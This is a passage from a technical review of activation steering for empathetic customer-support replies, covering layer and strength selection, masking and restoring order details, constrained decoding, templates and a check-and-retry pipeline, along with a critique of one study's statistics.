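Herbster and colleagues also compared steering all tokens with steering only the reply. This choice matters for facts supplied in the prompt, such as Alex's order number, which attention heads copy into the reply. Steering the prompt, as Shrivastava and colleagues' system does, changes the activations these heads copy from.

Steering only the reply, and not the prompt, weakened the effect. With the fixed vector, compassion fell from 78 to 62, while coherence rose from 87 to 93. But the prompt in this test contained an instruction to be dismissive, and steering the prompt probably weakened that instruction. A company whose prompt has no such instruction may lose less of the effect, so steering only the reply is a sensible default to test first.

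### Switching steering off for names and numbers

A more direct rule would be to stop steering whenever the model is writing a supplied value, but none of the studies discussed here tests this. DSAS and the two threshold rules come closest, but they base steering on how toxic, dishonest or dismissive a token looks, not on whether it is part of a fact.

The rule is hard to time because the activation at one token determines the next token, so the push that could displace "ORD" acts on the word before it. A simple version of the rule switches the push off once "ORD" appears and back on when the number is complete. This protects the digits, but it doesn't stop the model from leaving out the number entirely. If a style vector is more likely to cause omissions than wrong digits, as we would expect from the margin argument, this version protects against only the less common error.

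A better version runs the model twice at every step on the text so far, once with the vector and once without. If the most probable token in the unsteered run starts or continues a listed value, the system uses that token. Otherwise it uses the token chosen in the steered run. This roughly doubles the computation. The unsteered run also needs its own stored activations for the prompt and the reply, because otherwise attention would use the steered activations from earlier tokens.

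Even this version can fail if the steered words have already turned the reply into pure sympathy, because the order number may then have no natural place in the unsteered run either.

Testing the rule requires three versions of the same replies: one with ordinary steering, one with the rule, and one that uses the unsteered choice at an equal number of random tokens. The random version is needed because any reduction in steering might prevent some errors. The rule must prevent more errors than the random version to show that names and numbers are the right tokens to protect.

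### How hard to steer, and at which layer

Shrivastava and colleagues examined layers separately from strengths. They measured how far apart the empathetic and formal vectors were in a 28-layer Llama-3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. The vectors differed most around layers 6 to 10, but the system steered at layer 16. They take this to mean that their way of choosing a strength doesn't necessarily find the layer where the styles separate best.

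A low cosine between two style vectors shows only that they differ, so it doesn't follow that layer 8 would have been better. Two random vectors would have a cosine near zero and score better on this measure than any real pair, although neither would produce a style. Shrivastava and colleagues also report the distance between the vectors, but for vectors of length one this equals √(2 − 2cos), so it adds no information.

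They used the same measure to choose how to compute the vectors. They chose principal component analysis because it gave an average cosine of 0.41 between the two styles, against 0.53 for a plain difference of averages. Their version analyses each difference together with its negative, which leaves the vector's sign undetermined, as in DRESS. Unless the code fixes the sign, a vector labelled "empathetic" may point away from empathy. In the same 3-billion-parameter model, the formal replies scored higher for empathetic vocabulary than the empathetic ones did (0.035 against 0.009). A reversed vector could explain this, but so could a crude word list.

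They also varied the steering strength, α, at the chosen layer. In the two models where the Hallucination Severity Index levelled off, the measure of tone kept rising and falling irregularly. This is plausible when the model always picks the most probable token, because a small increase in α may change nothing, or it may change one early word and, with it, the rest of the reply. Strength 3 therefore needs its own test even if strengths 2 and 4 both work.

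### Choosing a layer and a strength

Herbster and colleagues choose the setting with the highest trait score among those that keep at least 90 percent of normal coherence. The same rule works for facts if a limit on factual errors replaces the limit on coherence:

1. Before generating anything, decide what share of replies may contain a factual error.
2. Try a few strengths at several layers on about 100 messages each, and discard settings that barely change the style or make obvious errors.
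3. Run the remaining settings on several hundred messages, and count the replies with a factual error.
4. For each setting, calculate the upper end of the 95 percent range for its error rate, and discard the setting if that exceeds the limit.
5. Choose the setting with the highest style score among those left, and test it once more on new messages.

Each model needs its own search for the best layers to steer. In Herbster and colleagues' experiments, these were layers 26 and 29 of 80 in Llama and layer 32 of 64 in Qwen. They found that very early and very late layers were of little use, so a search can focus on the middle. They also say a small test set is enough because the differences between layers are large. That is true for the style score, but factual errors are rarer, so measuring them takes many more messages.

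The numbers in this table are invented. They show six settings tested on 600 messages each, with a limit of 5 percent.

| Layer | α | Replies recognised as empathetic | Replies with a factual error | Error rate | Upper end of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4% | 12 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 2 | 41% | 14 | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 4 | 70% | 24 | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| 14 | 2 | 63% | 18 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
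| 14 | 4 | 88% | 33 | 5.5% | 7.6% |
| 18 | 2 | 52% | 15 | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| 18 | 4 | 79% | 60 | 10.0% | 12.7% |

The rule selects layer 14 at α = 2. Layer 10 at α = 4 produces a stronger style and has a measured error rate under 5 percent, but its true rate could be almost 6 percent. Testing more messages might show that it is within the limit. If 63 percent is too weak, the company can try α = 3 at layer 14 or one of the selective methods, and add the result as another row.

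The final test on new messages matters because the winning setting may have won partly by luck. With six settings, one is likely to look somewhat safer than it is, and this effect grows with the number of settings the company tries. The table should also have a row for replies that get their style from an instruction in the prompt. If those replies have a stronger style and no more errors, the company has no reason to steer.

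## Masking, restoring and enforcing exact facts

Weaker or more selective steering still leaves the model to write the order number itself. The company already has ORD-1234 on file, so software can hide the number during generation and restore it afterwards, force the model to write it, print it in a fixed sentence, or reject replies that lack it. These methods protect only facts whose correct values are supplied in advance.

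*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026), which studies vectors as a way to store past experience, also suggests keeping facts out of the vector. Its results support storing skills in vectors and keeping facts in the text, as in an earlier system called Neural Procedural Memory. Models tie a detail to the thing it describes and retrieve it by its position, so a fact has to be in the text before the model can connect it to anything.

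### Alex's order in Defactualize-Steer-Rehydrate

Shrivastava and colleagues' system, Defactualize-Steer-Rehydrate (DSR), follows an earlier paper, *Disentangling Style and Semantics for Calendar-Driven Text Generation*, which Shrivastava, Bajpai and Mundotiya presented at the data-mining conference PAKDD in 2026. That paper also paired activation steering with a knowledge graph, a set of typed items and the links between them. The support study extends the calendar paper's method for building test cases.

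DSR handles a message in five steps:

1. Text patterns, a name finder and word lists extract the values. Each goes into a small knowledge graph with its type and a salience score, which ranks its importance.
2. The system replaces every value with the placeholder for its type, longest value first. "Alex, order ORD-1234 delayed" might become "[NAME], order [ORDER_ID] [ISSUE]".
3. The model writes a reply to the masked message while the system adds the style vector at every token.
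4. The system replaces each placeholder in the reply with the stored value of that type. If there are several, it uses the one with the highest salience.
5. It deletes any placeholder that has no stored value or that the model has misspelled.

The longest-first rule ensures that "Wireless headphones" becomes one placeholder, even if "headphones" is also on the list.

The texts used to compute the style vector also contain placeholders. An empathetic example might read "I'm so sorry about [ORDER_ID], [NAME]", and its counterpart "Order [ORDER_ID] is delayed". This keeps real order numbers out of the vector, but if the empathetic examples contain fewer placeholders than their counterparts, the vector will push the model to omit placeholders.

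After masking, the model still has to copy the placeholder exactly. "[ORDER_ID]" might consist of five tokens, and the model has to get all of them right under the same steering that could have changed the order number. A garbled order number looks valid and sends Alex's complaint to the wrong file, whereas software can recognise a garbled placeholder. DSR deletes it, so the reply omits the order number instead of giving a wrong one. The customer may then read "Your order is delayed", or a sentence with a gap where the number should be.

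Only the graph's salience scores, not the links between items, affect which value goes back into the reply, so a plain lookup table would do the same job. Both can restore the wrong value when a message contains two values of the same type. If Alex asks about ORD-1234 and ORD-5678, both become [ORDER_ID], and the reply gets the number with the higher salience in both places. Numbered placeholders, such as [ORDER_ID_1] and [ORDER_ID_2], would fix this. Masking can also replace ordinary words that match a name. If a customer called Will asks "will it arrive?", a replacement rule that ignores capital letters turns the question into "[NAME] it arrive?"

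Shrivastava and colleagues claim their algorithm guarantees that every entity in the reply either comes from the message or gets removed. The algorithm doesn't guarantee this, because it removes only placeholders. If the model writes in ordinary words that the parcel will arrive on Thursday, the date stays in the reply even if the message didn't mention it.

### What the test found

DSR was tested on six Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Each model answered 100 of the 600 invented support cases in both an empathetic and a formal style, for 1,200 replies in total. Average entity coverage ranged from 1.2 percent for the smallest model to 3.7 percent for the 8-billion-parameter one. Since each case has about 7.5 values, even the best model included only about one value in every three or four replies.

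The comparison with steering alone used the empathetic style, Llama-2-7B-chat and another 100 cases. Coverage was 0.0000 with steering alone and 0.0056 with DSR. Of the roughly 750 values the replies could have contained, steering alone preserved none and DSR preserved about four. DSR recovered urgency more often than any other type of value, so those four may not include any order numbers.

The formal replies had higher coverage. Shrivastava and colleagues also report a coverage of 0.0193 for both styles together, which implies about 0.033 for the formal replies. That is 25 values per 100 replies, six times as many as in the empathetic ones. The difference could come from a vector that discourages placeholders, or from the tendency of formal letters to cite reference numbers.

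#### Where the placeholders went

Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the low coverage to the model leaving out placeholders as it writes. They point out that none of the 1,200 replies was malformed or contained a leftover placeholder. But no placeholder could be left over, because step 5 deletes any that the system can't fill in. A model that never wrote [ORDER_ID] and one that always wrote [ORDER-ID] would both end up with zero leftover placeholders and zero coverage. Counting exact and misspelled placeholders in the raw output would show whether the model omitted them or misspelled them. A more tolerant search could recover misspelled placeholders, but not omitted ones.

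It's also unclear whether steering contributed to the loss, because the test has no unsteered replies. The zero for steering alone is strange because the model generated those replies from the real, unmasked message, yet didn't write the customer's name in any of the hundred attempts.

The repetition penalty described earlier is another possible cause, especially if it applies to tokens in the prompt. In its usual form, it divides a positive token score by 1.3, so a score of 20 drops to 15.4. In the earlier two-token example, that loss of 4.6 points would reduce the chance of copying a token from 99 percent to about 50 percent. Placeholders are especially vulnerable because they all share the same brackets, so writing one makes the next less likely. Running the same cases at α = 0, with and without the penalty, would separate its effect from that of steering.

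#### The reported significance

Shrivastava and colleagues report an effect size of d = 0.225 for the gain in coverage and a p-value of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, after correcting for multiple comparisons. These figures don't fit 100 replies per group. For two independent groups of n replies each,

t = d · √(n/2) = 0.225 · √50 ≈ 1.6

which gives a p-value of about 0.11 before any correction. Treating the replies as pairs raises t to 2.25 and lowers the uncorrected p-value to about 0.03, which is still far from the reported one. The difference in reply length has a larger effect size in the same table, 0.366, but a weaker significance label. With equal group sizes and the same test, that can't happen.

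Counting replies leads to the same conclusion. A case has at most ten values, so a reply that contains one of them has a coverage of at least 0.1. An average of 0.0056 over 100 replies therefore means at most five contained any values. If masking made no difference, each of those five would have been as likely to occur with steering alone, and the chance that all five occur in the same condition would be 2 · (1/2)⁵, or 6 percent. The chance would fall below 1 in 10,000 only with 15 or more such replies.

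A mix-up of sample sizes could explain the discrepancy. With 600 replies per group, d = 0.225 gives t ≈ 3.9 and an uncorrected p-value of about 1 in 10,000, which nearly matches the reported number. This is only a guess, but Shrivastava and colleagues say they have released their code, cached vectors and raw scores, and the scores for the 100 cases should be enough to show whether it is right.

#### Whether the style survived

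They also conclude that masking didn't detectably weaken the style, but in the same comparison the score for empathetic vocabulary fell from 0.0100 to 0.0052. That effect (0.330) is larger than the effect on coverage, though it wasn't significant after correction. Masking could plausibly cause such a loss, because DSR hides the problem, the urgency and the sentiment along with the name and the number. The model then has to write a consoling reply with no information about what went wrong or how the customer feels about it.

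The style was weak to begin with. The empathetic replies scored higher for empathetic vocabulary than the formal ones in only two of the six models. Readability differed more consistently between the two styles, so the vectors changed the writing, but a customer might not notice any empathy.

The idea behind DSR remains reasonable despite these results. They show that replacing a placeholder with the right value is easy, but that the system must also make sure the model writes the placeholder.

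### Forcing the value into the reply

Constrained decoding restricts which tokens the model can output. It acts on the token scores after the last layer without changing the activations, so it can be combined with any style vector. Two kinds of rule are useful here.

One way to enforce exact facts is to use a list of allowed strings. Once the model has written "ORD-", the software permits only tokens that continue a stored order number. If the only stored number is ORD-1234, the model has to write "123" and then "4", however much the steering vector raises the probability of other tokens. This rules out ORD-1243, but the model can still omit the number.

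The other rule requires a string to appear somewhere. The software can't simply wait until the end and append the number, because the result would be "We are so very sorry. ORD-1234". Instead it keeps several unfinished replies in play and compares them by their total log probability. In the earlier example, "ORD" led "and" by 1.5 − 0.25α. At α = 8 it trails by 0.5, so "and" has a probability of 62 percent and "ORD" 38 percent. Ordinary decoding chooses "and" and may never return to the number. Suppose that after "and", the best remaining place for the number has a probability of only 5 percent. If everything else is equally likely, the totals are

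"ORD" now: log 0.38 ≈ −0.97

"and" now, "ORD" later: log 0.62 + log 0.05 ≈ −3.47

The search keeps the first version, which has the number in the right place. A variant of the search by Lu, Welleck and colleagues, which *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (2024) cites, looks several tokens ahead and favours unfinished replies that are likely to reach the required strings soon. Following several replies at once takes more computation than following one, and looking ahead takes more still.

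Neither rule checks what the reply says about the number, and entity coverage doesn't either. If ORD-1234 is late and ORD-5678 has arrived, a reply that swaps the two satisfies every constraint but gives Alex the wrong status for both orders. Placeholders that name the role, such as [DELAYED_ORDER] and [DELIVERED_ORDER], might make swaps rarer, because the role is then available to the model when it writes the value. These methods don't work for facts the model has to recall, such as whether the headphones survive rain. If the software already had the answer, it could put it in the prompt as a supplied fact.

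None of the steering studies discussed here combines a style vector with constrained decoding. One reason to test the combination before relying on it is that a strong vector can make every continuation containing the required number improbable, so the search has to choose among awkward sentences. The output would still contain every required string, so coverage would be perfect, and only a reader or a fluency score could reveal the problem.

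### Fixed sentences with styled text around them

A template takes the facts out of the model's hands. Someone writes a sentence such as "Order [ORDER_ID] for [PRODUCT] is delayed", and software fills in the slots. The steered model writes only the opening and the closing:

1. The model writes a greeting and an apology with the vector on.
2. The software appends the completed sentence.
3. The model reads everything so far and writes the closing with the vector on.

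The number can't go missing or change. It also can't end up in the wrong role, because a person decided what the sentence says about it. None of the other methods prevents that second kind of error.

The drawback is that a fixed, plain sentence interrupts the style. It sounds like a form in the middle of a sympathetic letter and would be absurd in a Shakespearean one. The company can write a separate version of each sentence for each style, which is manageable for ten situations and two tones but not for a system that has to answer anything. The styled text can also contradict the fixed sentence. For example, the model could open with "I'm so glad your headphones arrived safely" and still leave the slots intact. Banning digits in the styled text stops the model from adding a second order number, but it doesn't prevent this kind of contradiction.

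Writing styled text from stored data is an established task. *Stylized Data-to-Text Generation* (2023) defines it as producing coherent text in a given style from tables or attribute-value pairs, and uses examples from online shopping. The closest steering work is *TimpaTeks* (Diandaru, Hanif and colleagues, 2026), which steers diffusion language models to change an existing text in place. These models can revise a text at any position instead of writing from left to right, so one could in principle hold "ORD-1234" fixed and restyle everything around it, including the rest of the factual sentence. The experiments in *TimpaTeks* cover the sentiment of film reviews and a synthetic collection called CatDog, so using the method in customer support would need a separate test.

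### Checking the reply and trying again

The simplest method leaves generation alone. Software compares the finished reply with the list of required values, and if one is missing or altered, the model writes another reply. If each attempt passes with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Suppose a reply needs three values and the model includes each one 90 percent of the time. Then q is 0.9³, or 73 percent, and at least one of three attempts succeeds 98 percent of the time. If the model includes each value only 30 percent of the time, q is under 3 percent, and at least one of ten attempts succeeds only 24 percent of the time. Retrying therefore works well for occasional errors but helps little when the vector routinely drops values.

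The attempts also have to differ. With the settings that Shrivastava and colleagues used, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so a second attempt would repeat the first. The software can instead sample tokens at random or lower α each time. Lowering α also makes the model more likely to keep the number.

Retrying can't remove errors that the check doesn't detect. Suppose 10 percent of replies have an error the check catches, 2 percent have one it misses, and 88 percent are fine. After enough retries, every reply passes, but 2 out of 90, or 2.2 percent, are still wrong. A check for strings misses correct strings used in the wrong role, and it misses invented promises unless it also looks for them.

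The check may also let through more of the replies with little style, because they probably keep the facts more often. Style scores therefore have to come from the replies that customers receive.

*A Decoupled Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Text Style Transfer* (Zhang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to poetry and the tone of particular brands. One language model divides the rewriting into subtasks, other models carry them out, and the framework checks its own output. This check applies to style transfer in general and needs no style vector. DSR has a basic form of check-and-regenerate, because it switches to an unsteered reply when the output is empty, truncated or too long. That never happened in 1,200 replies, but the rule would have triggered often if it had also covered missing placeholders.

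### A pipeline for Alex's order

The following design combines masking with a check and an unsteered fallback. No one has tested it as a whole, and the settings in the example are invented.

1. *Take the values from the order record.* The record says Alex, ORD-1234 and Wireless headphones, so nothing depends on a name finder. Each value gets its own placeholder: [NAME], [ORDER_ID] and [PRODUCT].
2. *Mask only those values.* The model sees "[NAME], order [ORDER_ID] for [PRODUCT] delayed". The delay and any sign of anger stay in the message, because an empathetic reply has to respond to them.
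3. *Generate with the vector on.* The prompt asks for each placeholder exactly once. Steering starts at α = 2, applies to the reply but not the prompt, and runs without a repetition penalty.
4. *Check the raw text.* Each placeholder has to appear exactly once. The check also rejects unknown or misspelled placeholders, any digit, and words such as "refund", "cancelled" or "Thursday" that the record doesn't support.
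5. *Retry once at α = 1.*
6. *Fall back.* If the second attempt fails too, the model writes a reply with no vector and an instruction to sound empathetic. The same check applies. If that reply also fails, the customer gets a fixed template.
7. *Restore the values in one pass and check again.* A single pass matters for a shop that sells a "Personalised [NAME] mug", because a second search would put Alex's name into the product.

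In a first attempt, the model might write "We are so very sorry, [NAME]. We know how frustrating this is." The software rejects this because [ORDER_ID] and [PRODUCT] are missing. At α = 1, the model might write "I'm so sorry, [NAME]. Order [ORDER_ID] for your [PRODUCT] is delayed, and I know how frustrating the wait must be." This passes, and Alex receives a reply with his name and the correct order number and product.

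Requiring each placeholder exactly once is stricter than necessary, because the check would reject a warm reply that uses the customer's name twice. But the rule also catches a model that has started to repeat itself, and it rejects a reply that uses [ORDER_ID] correctly and then uses it again in a sentence that says something different about the order. The company can relax the rule for [NAME] and keep it for [ORDER_ID].

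The fallback needn't sound cold. *HyperSteer* (2025) reports that a prompt asking for the desired concept beat other steering methods on AxBench, a steering benchmark. AxBench tests concepts rather than tones of voice, so the company should compare the style of its fallback replies with that of its usual ones.

It should also record which step produced each reply. If 60 percent of steered attempts pass at α = 2 and 70 percent of the remainder pass at α = 1, steering produces 88 percent of the replies and the fallback produces 12 percent. The fallback would produce far more with models like those in Shrivastava and colleagues' test. Their best model recovered an average of 0.28 values per reply, so at most 9 percent of its replies can have contained three. The fallback would therefore have produced at least 91 percent of the replies for that model and at least 97 percent for the smallest model.

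The pipeline guarantees that the order ID, product name and customer name are exact, but it guarantees very little about the sentences around them. "Order [ORDER_ID] for your [PRODUCT] is on its way, [NAME]" passes every check in step 4 even if the parcel is still in a warehouse. To find that error, a second model or a person has to compare the reply's claims with the order record. Fallback replies need the same comparison, because an unsteered model can make the same mistake.
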